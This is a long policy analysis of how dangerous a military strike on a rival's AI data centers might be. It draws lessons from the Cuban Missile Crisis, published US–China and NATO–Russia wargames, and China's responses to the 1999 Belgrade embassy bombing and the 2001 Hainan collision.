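The nuclear weapons were even more important. On 18 October, McNamara stressed that every attack plan assumed there were no operational nuclear weapons in Cuba, and would have to change substantially if there might be any. On 20 October, McCone admitted that the CIA did not know whether warheads had reached Cuba, though they had been arriving since 4 October. By the time Kennedy announced the blockade, Cuba had warheads for the medium-range missiles and dozens of smaller ones for use against an invasion.

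The Soviet general Anatoly Gribkov, who had helped plan the deployment, revealed the existence of these smaller weapons at a conference in Havana in January 1992. Later research put the number at about 98, with 80 for short-range cruise missiles, 12 for battlefield rockets and 6 bombs for the Il-28s. During the crisis, Soviet troops moved some of the cruise missiles near the American naval base at Guantánamo.

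On the first evening of the crisis, a CIA official described an unusual facility at Bejucal, south of Havana, as the best candidate for nuclear storage, though he called the evidence totally inadequate. The journalist Michael Dobbs reported in *One Minute to Midnight* (2008) that Bejucal did hold the warheads for the medium-range missiles, and that American analysts had discounted it partly because its security looked too light.

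### How dangerous a strike would have been

These discoveries make the invasion look far more dangerous than it did in 1962. American planners expected about 18,500 casualties in the first ten days, assuming that nobody used nuclear weapons. McNamara later wrote that if Soviet troops had used nuclear weapons against American troops, nobody should believe the United States would not have responded with its own.

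The danger of a one-day raid is harder to judge, since the Soviet battlefield weapons were there to fight off an invasion. But Kennedy's military advisers did not expect the raid to end that quickly. The danger therefore depended on whether a strike would have led to an invasion and whether Soviet officers would have used nuclear weapons to resist it. Suppose the chance of an invasion was 80 percent. If the chance of Soviet nuclear use against it was 2 percent, the strike carried about a 1.6 percent risk of leading to nuclear use in this way. If that chance was 25 percent, the risk was 20 percent.

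Historians disagree mostly about the second of these chances. Gribkov at first claimed that the Soviet commander in Cuba, General Issa Pliyev, had authority to use the battlefield weapons if Americans landed. Mark Kramer, a historian of the Cold War, challenged this in *Tactical Nuclear Weapons, Soviet Command Authority, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1993). Moscow had drafted an order that would have given Pliyev this authority in some circumstances, but the defense minister never signed it. On 22 October, Moscow told Pliyev to prepare to fight without using his nuclear weapons, and on 27 October it repeated that he could not use them without permission.

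Other evidence suggests that Khrushchev was more cautious than the Americans feared. When the Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov suggested answering the blockade with pressure on West Berlin, Khrushchev sharply rejected the idea. He was also alarmed when Fidel Castro urged him to strike the United States first if it invaded Cuba. The political scientist John Mueller argues in *Atomic Obsession* (2010) that neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev was willing to let the crisis become a nuclear war. Bundy later thought the risk had been at most about one in a hundred, while Sorensen remembered Kennedy putting the chance of war between one in three and even.

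Kramer is probably right about Pliyev's formal authority, which is a good reason to reject the highest estimates. But Khrushchev restrained himself during a blockade that killed nobody, and he might have behaved differently after several thousand Soviet deaths. Soviet leaders had considered letting Pliyev use battlefield nuclear weapons but decided against it, so they could have changed the order after an American landing. The officers who shot down the U-2 had already acted without permission, and the nuclear weapons apparently had no electronic locks to stop a commander from using them. Bundy's estimate of one in a hundred is for the crisis as it happened, and the risk after an air strike must have been considerably higher.

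### How far the case applies to data centers

A strike on a rival's data centers would probably miss some of its targets, which was also the main weakness of the Cuban plan. American pilots flew over Cuba freely, yet analysts found only about 60 percent of the missiles on an island the size of Tennessee. Outsiders know less about where China keeps its AI chips. The target list would also tend to grow, as it did for Cuba, because commanders would add air defenses and then the missiles or aircraft that could strike back. A president who approved a strike on three buildings should expect a much longer list within a week.

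The hidden facts in Cuba all made an attack more dangerous than it seemed. Hidden facts may not always have this effect, but a target state has more reason to hide its defenses and nuclear forces than its weaknesses.

In one respect, a data center is a safer target. The surviving Soviet missiles could have destroyed American cities within the hour, so the Chiefs had a strong reason to attack everything at once. Chips can't be fired at cities, so an attacker that missed some of them could wait and see, and might find it easier to stop. It could also attack at night and kill far fewer people than the several thousand Russians McNamara had in mind.

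The location matters more, and it suggests that striking a data center in China or Russia would carry a greater risk of escalation. Cuba was not Soviet territory, and McCone told Kennedy that Moscow had made no formal commitment to defend the missiles as its own bases. He thought this left the Soviets some freedom in whether and how to respond. A Chinese or Russian government whose own territory had been attacked would have much less. An attack on Soviet soil was the third move in Acheson's chain, while an American raid on a data center in China would start with an attack on Chinese soil.

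The nuclear balance was also much more favorable to the attacker in 1962. The United States had roughly ten times as many nuclear weapons able to reach the other side's homeland, and overwhelming conventional superiority in the Caribbean. Kennedy still thought the strike was too risky. Russia now has about as many nuclear weapons as the United States, and China has far more long-range missiles than the Soviet Union did then.

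Kennedy could show allies photographs of the missiles, and analysts could estimate when the missiles would be ready. Photographs can't show that a training run is about to produce a superintelligence, so a government planning to bomb a data center would have much more trouble persuading its allies or judging how long it could wait.

Kennedy could also keep the threat from growing without bombing, by using a blockade, because the Soviets had to bring every missile to Cuba by sea. American limits on selling advanced chips to China are a rough equivalent, but they are weaker because they do not stop Chinese production or smuggling.

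Kennedy could trade away the Jupiter missiles in Turkey, which were nearly obsolete, so the United States gave up little. In a dispute over AI, the equivalent offer would be for the attacker to halt its own frontier projects, a much larger sacrifice. Khrushchev could tell his colleagues that he had saved Cuba from invasion and got American missiles out of Turkey. A government told to shut down its most advanced AI project while its rival continued would have no comparable gain to show.

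## What wargames show about conventional strikes on the Chinese and Russian homelands

The United States, China and Russia have never deliberately bombed one another's interiors, so there is no record of how their leaders would respond. Governments and research institutes have tried to fill part of this gap with wargames, in which teams play opposing governments and face the consequences of each other's decisions. Umpires, dice or computer models determine the outcome of the fighting. Most of the published games that include attacks on the Chinese mainland are about a war over Taiwan, and researchers have only recently begun to run games about the AI race.

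### What a wargame can and cannot show

Thomas Schelling, who ran crisis games for American officials in the early 1960s, pointed out that nobody can list the things that would never occur to him. Someone playing the other side will think of some of them. A War on the Rocks article on wargaming argues that the value of a game played only once or twice lies in how and why the players made their decisions, so the discussion afterwards is essential. For example, it is worth knowing if the Chinese team thinks a war has begun when the American team thinks its raid is over, even if nobody in the game fires a nuclear weapon.

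Wargames do not give the probability of nuclear war. Designers choose scenarios that force hard decisions, so crises are more common in games than in the real world. The CSIS essay *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* warns that a game that begins with China committed to war and fully mobilized will steer players toward war. Another War on the Rocks article says that players tend to act more readily than real officials do, and that even a well-funded program could not run enough human games to control for all the differences between players.

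Wargame results also depend on who plays the opponent. *Artificial Instinct* (2024), from the National Security Institute at George Mason University, compared human and AI advisers to an American president in a crisis over Taiwan. The humans were more aggressive, and the Chinese team eventually decided to invade. But Americans played the Chinese team, and the institute acknowledges that they may have reasoned as Americans would.

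Replacing people with computers does not clearly solve this. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) cites research by the political scientist John Emery on early American attempts to use computer models as players, in which the models played more "rationally" but also used nuclear weapons more. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson describe a game in which AI players ran two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute. They conclude that nobody yet knows why AI players escalate, so it would be unwise to treat such games as forecasts of what Beijing would do.

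### Bombing the mainland in a war over Taiwan

The best-known public game is CSIS's *The First Battle of the Next War*, published in January 2023. CSIS ran it 24 times, simulating a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026. In most runs, the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion but lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. The game allowed strikes on the Chinese mainland, mostly from the air, according to Naval News' *CSIS Wargame*.

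The game did not include nuclear weapons, so an American player who bombed a Chinese port risked losing aircraft but not nuclear retaliation. It therefore can't show whether mainland strikes would lead to nuclear use. The authors relied on their own judgment when they advised American planners not to count on striking the mainland, because a president might refuse permission when the opponent has nuclear weapons. They also advised against flying over the mainland, since Chinese air defenses were too strong and the results would come too slowly to affect the battle.

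In the CSIS scenario, China has already started a major war and is killing American troops, yet the CSIS analysts still doubted that a president would approve attacks on Chinese soil. A president would have less reason to approve a raid on data centers in peacetime. Many of China's AI data centers are also far from the coast, so aircraft would have to make the kind of flight the analysts advised against.

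*Dangerous Straits* (2022) describes a game set in 2027 that CNAS ran with NBC's *Meet the Press* in spring 2022. The Chinese team opened by attacking American bases in Japan and Guam. The American team bombed targets on the mainland while trying to keep the attacks limited. Late in the game, the Chinese team set off a nuclear weapon near Hawaii as a warning, despite China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. The game is limited evidence that mainland strikes lead to nuclear use, because it was one run with heavy fighting on both sides, and a different Chinese team might have stopped short of the explosion.

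The CSIS researchers and colleagues at MIT then added nuclear weapons to their game and ran it 15 times, with a grant from the Pentagon. They published the results as *Confronting Armageddon* in December 2024. The Taipei Times (2024) called it the first large-scale unclassified simulation of a possible nuclear war over Taiwan. According to CSIS, five games ended with Chinese forces withdrawing from the island in stages under a ceasefire, and one ended with the Chinese forces there destroyed and the status quo restored. Three ended in what Cancian and Heginbotham, in *Wargaming Nuclear Deterrence and Its Failures in a U.S.–China Conflict over Taiwan*, call a nuclear holocaust.

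Three such endings in fifteen games do not establish a 20 percent risk. The researchers did not try to estimate the likelihood of nuclear use, and they played down political factors to concentrate on military ones. Even if the games had been a fair sample of real wars, the result would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 4 to 48 percent.

### What drove the players toward nuclear weapons

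Cancian and Heginbotham found that the pressure to use nuclear weapons was greatest when the Chinese invasion was failing and defeat might threaten the Communist Party's rule. Chinese players were then tempted to "gamble for resurrection", that is, to take a terrible risk because the alternative already looked ruinous. American diplomacy did more to dissuade them than American nuclear threats did. The researchers concluded that total victory was unachievable and that Washington should be ready both to fight a major conventional war and to offer China a face-saving way out.

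The Arms Control Association's *What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal* reports that American nuclear superiority did not enter into the Chinese teams' thinking about deterrence in these fifteen games. This somewhat supports the view that the balance of resolve matters more than the balance of nuclear forces, at least among the people who played.

Whether the Chinese players thought their nuclear forces were safe did matter. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Wargame Report* describes two exercises that CNAS ran in summer 2022, in which the Chinese teams had a larger and more varied arsenal than China has had in the past. They felt they could retaliate after any attack, which should make a panicked launch less likely. But the same arsenal let them threaten limited nuclear use, or carry it out. If the result carries over to real leaders, a raid that spared China's nuclear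 forces would avoid the danger of a panicked launch but not the danger of limited nuclear use.

Players can also mistake the purpose of an attack. The starkest example is Proud Prophet, a secret Pentagon game that involved some two hundred people over about two weeks in June 1983. Paul Bracken, a Yale professor who was involved, recounts in *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012) that the American side, with the war in Europe going badly, used a few nuclear weapons to show resolve and persuade Moscow to stop. The Soviet team saw an attack on its nation and its honor, and answered with an enormous salvo. The initial exchange caused about half a billion simulated deaths.

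Proud Prophet is weak evidence about conventional bombing because it was one game about limited nuclear strikes, the surviving official record is heavily censored, and the public account relies a good deal on Bracken. It is better evidence that a team can design an attack as a message and have the other team miss it completely, even when both teams are American and know the same theories.

### RAND's seventeen routes to Chinese nuclear use

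The RAND study by Geist and colleagues, *Denial Without Disaster*, volume 4, is sometimes mentioned alongside these games, but it is an analysis based on strategic theory and historical cases, not a wargame. It was commissioned by Air Force Global Strike Command, which operates American bombers and land-based nuclear missiles. The study examines how a war over Taiwan around 2030 might lead China to use nuclear weapons first, assuming that deterrence has failed and fighting has begun.

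Geist and colleagues warn that nuclear use might happen in a way that seems far-fetched. They want the Air Force to be able to defeat an invasion under any limits the president sets, including a ban on strikes on the mainland. This agrees with the CSIS advice, although the two teams used different methods. They add that bomber activity inside the United States could be escalatory even if the bombers attack nothing.

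The study's seventeen routes fall into six groups. The last column of the table applies each group to a one-night raid on data centers in peacetime, a case the study did not cover.

| Group of routes | Examples | Relevance to a one-night raid |
|---|---|---|
| Battlefield use | Using a nuclear weapon for a particular military effect, or to make up for weaker conventional forces | Low at first, because there is no battle to win |
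| Desperation and retaliation | Gambling for resurrection; using weapons before losing them | Low, unless China fears for its government or its nuclear forces |
| Differing perceptions | The two sides understand American aims or the forces involved differently | High, because a raid on commercial buildings has no obvious military purpose |
| Entanglement | Conventional and nuclear forces share technology, places or operations | Depends on the site and the route to it |
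| Accident | Human error; technical malfunction | Rises if either side puts its forces on alert |
| Third parties | Another state draws the two into a nuclear conflict, on purpose or not | Possible, especially if an ally's bases support the raid |

The routes that depend on China losing a war mostly drop out, while those that depend on misunderstanding remain.

### Reluctance among American players

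In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), the political scientist Reid Pauly studied records of crisis games played by American officials, officers and outside experts. He found that the players were strongly reluctant to use nuclear weapons, apparently more so than the American public is in surveys. They feared retaliation, but they also worried about what other countries would think and about the morality of nuclear use.

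Pauly's evidence that American players are reluctant to use nuclear weapons is a useful correction to the most frightening games. It fits with what Cunningham and Fravel found in Chinese military writings, but we cannot infer from American players how reluctant Chinese or Russian leaders would be. Reluctance to use nuclear weapons also does not imply caution about conventional ones. An official who rules out nuclear use may therefore find an air raid more attractive, and then leave the other side to decide whether to escalate further.

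### Games about Russia

The best-known public games about Russia concern the defense of NATO territory, so they give less guidance about conventional strikes on Russian soil. RAND's *Reinforcing Deterrence on NATO's Eastern Flank* (Shlapak and Johnson, 2016) drew on a series of games played in 2014 and 2015. Russian forces reached the outskirts of Tallinn or Riga, two Baltic capitals, within 60 hours. Shlapak and Johnson thought NATO would then have only bad options, including a bloody counteroffensive that could itself lead to escalation. The games were designed to estimate how many troops NATO needed, and they did not test how Moscow would respond to the bombing of Russia.

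In *The Bomb* (2020), the journalist Fred Kaplan describes two wargames held inside the Obama administration. In both, Russia invades a Baltic country and then uses a low-yield nuclear weapon against NATO. In one game, deputies decided to keep fighting with conventional weapons. In the other, their bosses in the cabinet decided that the United States had to answer with a nuclear weapon, and aimed it at Belarus, which had not taken part in the attack.

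The choice of Belarus suggests that even officials who were ready to use a nuclear weapon wanted to avoid hitting Russian territory. The two groups, from the same administration, also reached opposite decisions on the same facts, which is a good reason not to rely on any game played only once.

A more recent game has a similar limitation. In the National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), Russia anchors a drilling platform, with a naval escort, in Norwegian waters near the Arctic islands of Svalbard. NATO players had five turns, covering about a day, to decide whether it was a commercial venture or a military encroachment, and an AI system played the adversary. Players would also have to judge whether a data center was civilian or military, but a platform in a neighbor's waters is much easier to threaten than a data center inside Russia.

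The Ukrainian strikes since 2022 remain better evidence about attacks on Russian soil than any of these games.

### Games about the AI race

RAND has begun to study attacks on AI projects directly. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, published on 29 April 2026, introduces a game called Breakwater. The game is designed to explore when competitors in the race to AGI might use cyberattacks or military force to slow each other down, how their beliefs about AI timelines affect the risks they will take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. RAND paid for the work from its own income and gifts from supporters.

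Breakwater is the public wargame closest to the question of striking data centers. RAND describes its findings as initial observations and hypotheses from early plays. They can help improve the game, but a government should not base a strike policy on them.

RAND's other AI games have usually put all the players on the same side. In "Cyber Surprise", which RAND ran six times in 2025, they played the American president's most senior security advisers. They learned that China had built an AI system that was finding and repairing weaknesses in Chinese networks, which cut off American spying. Cyberattacks then hit American banks, factories and telecommunications, and the evidence pointed to China but did not prove it was responsible.

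*Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, an account in the newsletter Faster, Please!, describes players who were strikingly willing to escalate. Many wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or use what access they still had before it disappeared, and some raised the idea of stealing the model. Several reasoned that they had to "use it or lose it". Yet they knew very little about how capable the Chinese system was, or even whether the Chinese government had ordered the attacks.

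This game is the best evidence so far that fear of falling behind in AI could push officials toward the early steps of MAIM. But the players were all advising an American president, and there was no live Chinese team to retaliate, so the game tested their willingness to attack much better than their willingness to continue after retaliation. The scenario also had foreign cyberattacks already under way. Sabotaging a program is also a much smaller step than sending bombers, which the newsletter does not report anyone proposing.

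Players in another RAND exercise had trouble judging the threat itself. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, China has a national program to build AGI, and a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks Washington for help. The players had to judge whether the technical claims behind AGI timelines were true.

RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes seven two-hour games, held between June 2025 and April 2026, in which China was the attacker. Its campaign exploited American anger about AI and then moved on to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to decide who was responsible in time to respond, because protest, foreign influence, hacking and sabotage were hard to tell apart. A missile strike would not create that doubt. Slow attribution could give both governments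 time to calm down, but it could also make covert sabotage tempting or lead a government to punish the wrong country.

In 2023, CSIS ran crisis games as a randomized trial, in which experienced players faced rivals with different levels of AI. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that a rival's level of AI had no observable effect on the strategies players chose. This seems to conflict with the RAND exercise in which players who saw an advantage in having AGI first were more aggressive. The most likely explanation is that the CSIS players imagined better military software, an ordinary advantage that officials are used to rivals having, while the RAND players imagined an AI that might permanently end the competition. If so, the danger of a strike depends heavily on whether leaders come to believe that AI could do this.

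### From a war over Taiwan to a raid on data centers

The Taiwan games probably overstate the nuclear risk of a single raid that actually ends the same night. Their most dangerous moments came when China was losing a war in which it had a lot at stake. A government that had lost only two data centers would have little reason to risk using nuclear weapons.

In other ways, a peacetime raid would be harder to manage. When American players in a Taiwan game bomb a port full of invasion ships, the Chinese team knows why. By then, China has also chosen to fight and has had time to prepare its forces and its public. Chinese leaders facing a surprise raid on data centers would not know the reason for it and would have had no time to prepare.

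A conflict over data centers would also have to end differently. In the five games that ended with a phased withdrawal, the Chinese team could bring its troops home and get its prisoners back. After a raid on data centers, China would have no troops abroad to withdraw and would instead have to stop a project inside its own borders just after being bombed for it. None of the Taiwan games tested an offer that might make this easier, such as a halt by both countries.

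If China retaliated and the exchange continued, the conflict could become the kind of war the Taiwan games were built to study, and their warnings about a losing side would apply more directly. CNAS's *Over the Brink* (2024) draws on two more exercises to examine how Washington might manage nuclear threats in a long war over Taiwan. CSIS's *Lights Out?* (July 2025) reports 26 games about a Chinese blockade, a milder act than an invasion, and still finds escalatory pressures that are hard to contain.

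A game designed for this question would begin in peacetime, with specialists on China playing the Chinese leadership. The attacker would raid one site in some runs and thirty in others, and the designers could also vary whether it gave notice and whether it had halted its own AI projects. To distinguish reliably between a version that leads to nuclear use 10 percent of the time and one that does so 30 percent, researchers would need about 62 games of each. The three CSIS studies of Taiwan total 65 games.

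## How China behaved after the 1999 embassy bombing and the 2001 aircraft collision

Wargame players can only guess how Chinese leaders would respond to an American attack. Twice since the Cold War, those leaders have had to respond after encounters with American military aircraft killed Chinese citizens. In May 1999, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and in April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane near Hainan Island. China did not use force either time. *Managing Sino-American Crises*, published by the Carnegie Endowment in 2006, includes an American and a Chinese study of each crisis.

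### The bombing in Belgrade

Late on 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five 2,000-pound guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists and injuring more than twenty other people.

The outdated map that many accounts blame was only part of the American explanation, which Pickering presented to the Chinese government in June 1999 as President Clinton's envoy (*Pickering on Embassy Bombing*, 1999). The intended target was a Yugoslav military procurement office about 300 meters from the Chinese embassy. The CIA had the office's street address but not its coordinates, so an officer estimated its position from building numbers on parallel streets, a technique meant for soldiers finding their way on the ground, and picked the wrong building. A check against the list of protected sites missed the error because military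 and intelligence databases still had the embassy at an address it had left in 1996. One intelligence officer suspected a mistake, but after missed phone calls his doubts never reached senior commanders.

The CIA's director, George Tenet, told Congress that this was the only target his agency had picked in the 11-week campaign, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA's One Choice of Target in War Led to Embassy Blast* (1999). This made the American account harder for China to believe. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *U.S.-led NATO's Attack on the Chinese Embassy* (2000) gives five reasons for rejecting that account, which amount to saying that the United States must have known where the embassy was, that nobody would choose a bombing target by such a method, and that so many checks could not all have failed. CBS News' *Envoy Fails To Soothe Beijing* quotes the foreign minister,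 Tang Jiaxuan, telling Pickering that China could not accept that the bombing was a mistake.

Pickering's explanation that the bombing was a mistake is more plausible than a plot. Some of the database errors dated from 1997, and the bombing hurt Clinton, who wanted better relations with China and its cooperation over Kosovo. But a reputation for precision makes a mistake hard to believe, and an attacker that hit the wrong building in a raid on data centers would face the same disbelief.

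Chinese leaders were also suspicious before the bombs fell. NATO had gone to war without asking the UN Security Council for approval, and Clinton had just turned down a deal on China's entry to the World Trade Organization (WTO), embarrassing Premier Zhu Rongji during his visit to Washington.

### Protests, suspended talks and compensation

The Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, met on the morning of 8 May. According to Paul Godwin's chapter in Scobell and Wortzel's *Chinese National Security Decisionmaking Under Stress* (2005), it decided that China would condemn the bombing, call for a Security Council meeting, send an aircraft to Belgrade, guide the protests at home and deploy enough police to keep order. None of these measures was military. Godwin relies on an insider account published under a pseudonym, so the details are uncertain.

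The authorities bused students to the American embassy in Beijing, but the crowds soon became larger and angrier than officials had expected. Protesters threw rocks and a few Molotov cocktails, and embassy staff began destroying sensitive documents. In Chengdu, protesters burned the American consul general's residence. On 9 May, Vice President Hu Jintao went on television to support the protests and urge people to obey the law. The next day, the police began admitting only groups with written permission, and by 12 May the demonstrations were over. Chinese media did not report the American apologies until 11 May.

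China also suspended talks on arms control, nonproliferation and human rights, as well as high-level military exchanges. Susan Shirk, a State Department official, said that China had broken off cooperation "in pretty much every area" (USIA, *5/20 DAS Susan Shirk Worldnet on U.S.-China Relations*, 1999). Tang demanded a public apology, a full investigation, prompt publication of the results and severe punishment of those responsible. Clinton apologized on camera on 10 May. President Jiang Zemin at first declined a hotline call from Clinton but spoke to him on 14 May.

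China chose not to use some of its diplomatic leverage. It had threatened to block any UN peace plan for Yugoslavia unless the bombing stopped, but on 10 June, as NATO suspended its campaign, China abstained and let the plan pass. In July, the United States agreed to pay $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead. In December, it agreed to pay $28 million for the embassy, and China agreed to pay about $2.9 million for damage to American diplomatic buildings. By then the two governments had reached a deal on China's entry to the WTO and resumed defense talks. The CIA later fired one employee and disciplined six, but China never accepted the American explanation that the bombing was a mistake.

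### The collision near Hainan

On 1 April 2001, two Chinese navy fighters intercepted an American EP-3 surveillance plane over the South China Sea. One fighter collided with the plane and broke up. Searchers never found its pilot, Wang Wei. The damaged EP-3 landed without permission at a military airfield on Hainan, where China detained the 24 crew members for 11 days.

The other Chinese pilot said the fighters were 400 meters away when the EP-3 turned toward them. The EP-3's commander said Wang flew within ten feet of his plane, then within five, and struck a propeller on his third approach. Godwin finds the Chinese version unsupportable, partly because Wang had a history of flying this way. Neither side should have been surprised, because China had complained in May 2000 that American flights were coming too close to its coast, and Washington had protested twice that winter about aggressive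 interceptions.

The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, asked for a meeting as soon as he heard about the 2001 collision, but he first met a Chinese official about twelve hours after it happened. It was a Sunday, and ADST's *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016), an oral history by American diplomats, reports that there was "no one home" at the Foreign Ministry. Wu (2008), in *Managing Crisis and Sustaining Peace between China and the United States*, notes that Chinese leaders were out of Beijing planting trees.

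By then the American military command in the Pacific had publicly asked China to return the plane and crew, and even to speed up any repairs. Wu, a Chinese scholar of US-China relations, thinks this seemed arrogant to Beijing and ruled out quiet diplomacy. On 2 April, President George W. Bush publicly demanded access to the crew, and three American destroyers on their way home moved closer to Hainan. Jiang replied by demanding that the United States accept full responsibility, apologize and stop its surveillance flights near China.

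The crisis began to ease on 3 and 4 April. The White House withdrew the destroyers, refused a request to send an aircraft carrier and put the State Department in charge. American officials were able to see the crew. China now demanded only an apology in exchange for releasing the crew.

It took six more days to agree on the wording. American drafts moved from "regret" to "sorry" to "very sorry". On the last day, China also asked for a signature on a document blaming the United States for the collision, and Prueher insisted on removing that language. In the final text, *Letter from Ambassador Prueher to Chinese Minister of Foreign Affairs Tang* (Prueher, 2001), Prueher told Wang's family that Americans were "very sorry for their loss". He was also "very sorry" that the plane had entered Chinese airspace and landed without verbal clearance, but he did not accept blame for the collision. The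 Chinese press called this an apology, Washington said it was not one, and each government published a Chinese translation that suited its own position.

The crew left China on 12 April, and the EP-3 was shipped out in pieces in July. China asked for $1 million to cover its costs and refused the $34,567 that the United States offered.

### How well the pattern holds

Accounts of the two crises suggest that Chinese leaders assume the harm was intended, make a moral demand, delay contact, avoid military reprisal and later build up their forces. Only some of these behaviors appear in both cases.

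Chinese leaders did not always assume that the United States had acted deliberately. In 1999, they believed the attack was deliberate, although Wu says they suspected "rogue elements" in the American military and intelligence services, not Clinton. In 2001, they privately concluded that the collision was an accident but still held the United States responsible. Both cases fit better with Wu's broader observation that Beijing first asks who is to blame, then expects that side to make amends.

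China made moral demands both times but also compromised. It never got the severe punishments it wanted in 1999, and it settled for "very sorry" in 2001. In each case its leaders wanted to restore relations with Washington, partly for trade, investment and technology.

Scholars disagree about why contact was slow. Godwin thinks China prolonged both crises on purpose, so that the United States would look like the petitioner and Jiang would look tough. Wu puts more weight on poor information, the lack of a standing crisis body and the difficulty of gathering the top leaders. Wu's explanation probably fits the first hours, when nobody in Beijing had much to gain from silence, and Godwin's probably fits some of the delay that followed. In 1999, for example, China made Pickering wait until June to give his explanation.

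Lower-level contact was faster in 1999, when the American ambassador reached the Foreign Ministry on the first morning. But both crises unfolded slowly. If missiles were heading for Chinese data centers, a twelve-hour silence could last through the whole attack and the decision on how to respond.

Jessica Chen Weiss, an American political scientist, argues in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* (2013) that allowing anti-foreign protests signals resolve to other countries, because the protests are hard to suppress and could turn against the government. Preventing them signals a willingness to compromise. On her account, Beijing signaled resolve in 1999 and a willingness to compromise in 2001, when it stopped students from demonstrating. Wu suggests a simpler explanation for the difference, that the crowds of 1999 had frightened the leadership. Both may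 be true, but a foreign government would find it hard to tell whether protests showed resolve or a loss of control.

China did not retaliate militarily in either case, although holding 24 American service members in 2001 was a kind of coercion. Godwin points out that China's bargaining strategy depended on favorable conditions. In 1999, the United States admitted its mistake at once, and in 2001, China held the crew and the plane. After a deliberate strike on its data centers, China would have neither advantage and would need another way to pressure the attacker.

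The arms build-up is clearest after the 1999 bombing. In an October 2000 defense white paper, China identified the United States as the main threat to global stability and said it had to strengthen its own military. Fiona Cunningham argues in *Strategic Substitution* (2022) that the bombing helped convince Chinese leaders that they had too few ways to pressure the United States without threatening nuclear war. They invested in conventional missiles, cyberattack capabilities and anti-satellite weapons.

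China's military build-up began before the bombing. Wu traces an earlier acceleration to March 1996, when the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups toward Taiwan in response to Chinese missile tests. Beijing announced a 17.7 percent increase in its defense budget in March 2001, a month before the collision. The collision does not seem to have led to a new program.

### Later episodes

In December 2016, China seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea and returned it within a week. The National Security Archive compares the episode with the detention of the EP-3.

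In early February 2023, a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, and an American fighter shot it down off South Carolina. China said it was a civilian weather balloon that had blown off course. China expressed regret before the shootdown and protested afterwards. Its defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The American secretary of state had already postponed a trip to Beijing. China did not retaliate with force. Twelve days after the shootdown, it sanctioned two American arms companies, but gave arms sales to Taiwan as the reason.

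The balloon affair fits the pattern of delayed contact and military restraint, but it ended without an apology. President Biden publicly refused to give one, and Beijing still received his secretary of state four months later. The case is weak evidence, though, because nobody died and it was China's balloon that had entered another country's airspace.

China has been more willing to use its armed forces over territory it claims. In June 2020, 20 Indian soldiers died in hand-to-hand fighting with Chinese troops on the two countries' disputed border. China took eight months to acknowledge four deaths of its own, which made it easier to avoid escalation. After Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, China fired ballistic missiles into the waters around the island and cut military channels with Washington. Risky interceptions like the one that killed Wang also became common again. The Pentagon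 said in October 2023 that it had recorded more than 180 in two years, more than in the previous decade.

### What the two crises imply about a strike on Chinese soil

One reading of the 1999 bombing and the 2001 collision is that China can absorb a deadly attack without using force. The bombing supports this reading even if it was an accident, because Chinese leaders believed it was deliberate when they decided how to respond. They held back despite furious crowds and criticism for being soft on Washington, so they might also hold back after a raid on one data center that killed only a few people.

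The other reading is that the two crises are weak evidence of how China would respond to an attack on its own territory. The embassy was thousands of kilometers away, the attack on it was clearly over, and China had little reason to expect that NATO, though still bombing Yugoslavia, would bomb Beijing. After a deliberate raid on Chinese territory, China's leaders would have to consider whether more attacks were coming, and they might fear that restraint would invite one.

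China was also much weaker then. In 1999, its economy was about a ninth the size of America's at market exchange rates, and only about twenty of its missiles could carry nuclear weapons to the continental United States. Its economy is now nearly two-thirds the size of America's, and it has far more nuclear weapons and a conventional missile that can reach parts of the United States. China built some of its current means of retaliation partly because it lacked them in 1999.

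Two cases would be weak evidence even if they more closely resembled a strike on data centers. If China had a 30 percent chance of using force in each crisis, there would still be about a 50 percent chance that it used force in neither.

The 1996 Taiwan crisis is a useful comparison because sovereignty was at stake. China used missile tests as a signal, but it announced their times and places in advance and privately told Washington that it would not attack the small islands held by Taiwan. The United States kept its carriers out of the Taiwan Strait, and Wu thinks China would very likely have responded further if they had entered it. Cautious leaders can still order a military response when they think territory is at stake, while trying to limit it.

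The doubts about applying these cases to a strike on Chinese soil are more convincing than the arguments for doing so. The crises are good evidence that Chinese leaders can control public anger and put long-term interests ahead of revenge, which makes immediate nuclear use after a small raid less likely. But they do little to show that China would forgo a conventional reply.

Both crises also ended in a way that would be difficult to repeat after a deliberate strike. In each case an American president expressed regret for something he said he had not intended, and China could present this to its public as an apology. A president who had bombed a data center on purpose could offer condolences to the families and pay for the building, but he could not call the raid a mistake. If he meant to stop China from rebuilding, he also could not promise not to strike again.

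## Public and elite pressure to retaliate

After the embassy bombing in 1999, Chinese leaders had to deal with an angry public as well as with Washington. Political scientists describe two ways domestic opinion can push a leader toward force. Audience costs are the political damage a leader suffers for backing down after a public threat or promise, such as lost votes or, in an authoritarian state, lost support among senior colleagues. Provocation is an attack or insult that makes its targets more willing to fight.

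### Why the two ideas predict different things

Audience costs, which James Fearon introduced in a 1994 article, arise when a leader breaks a public commitment, so a government that never promised to defend a data center faces none if it does nothing. But the attack itself can still provoke the public to want revenge, even if the leader has said nothing.

Suppose the United States bombs a Chinese data center and kills twenty people, and Beijing has never said how it would respond. Chinese leaders could let the matter drop fairly easily if audience costs were the only pressure on them, but not if provocation matters too. If Beijing had instead publicly promised to retaliate for any interference, and a cyberattack ruined a training run without hurting anyone, most of the pressure would come from the promise. An attacker worried about audience costs would act before its rival made any commitments,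 while one worried about provocation would try to avoid deaths and publicity.

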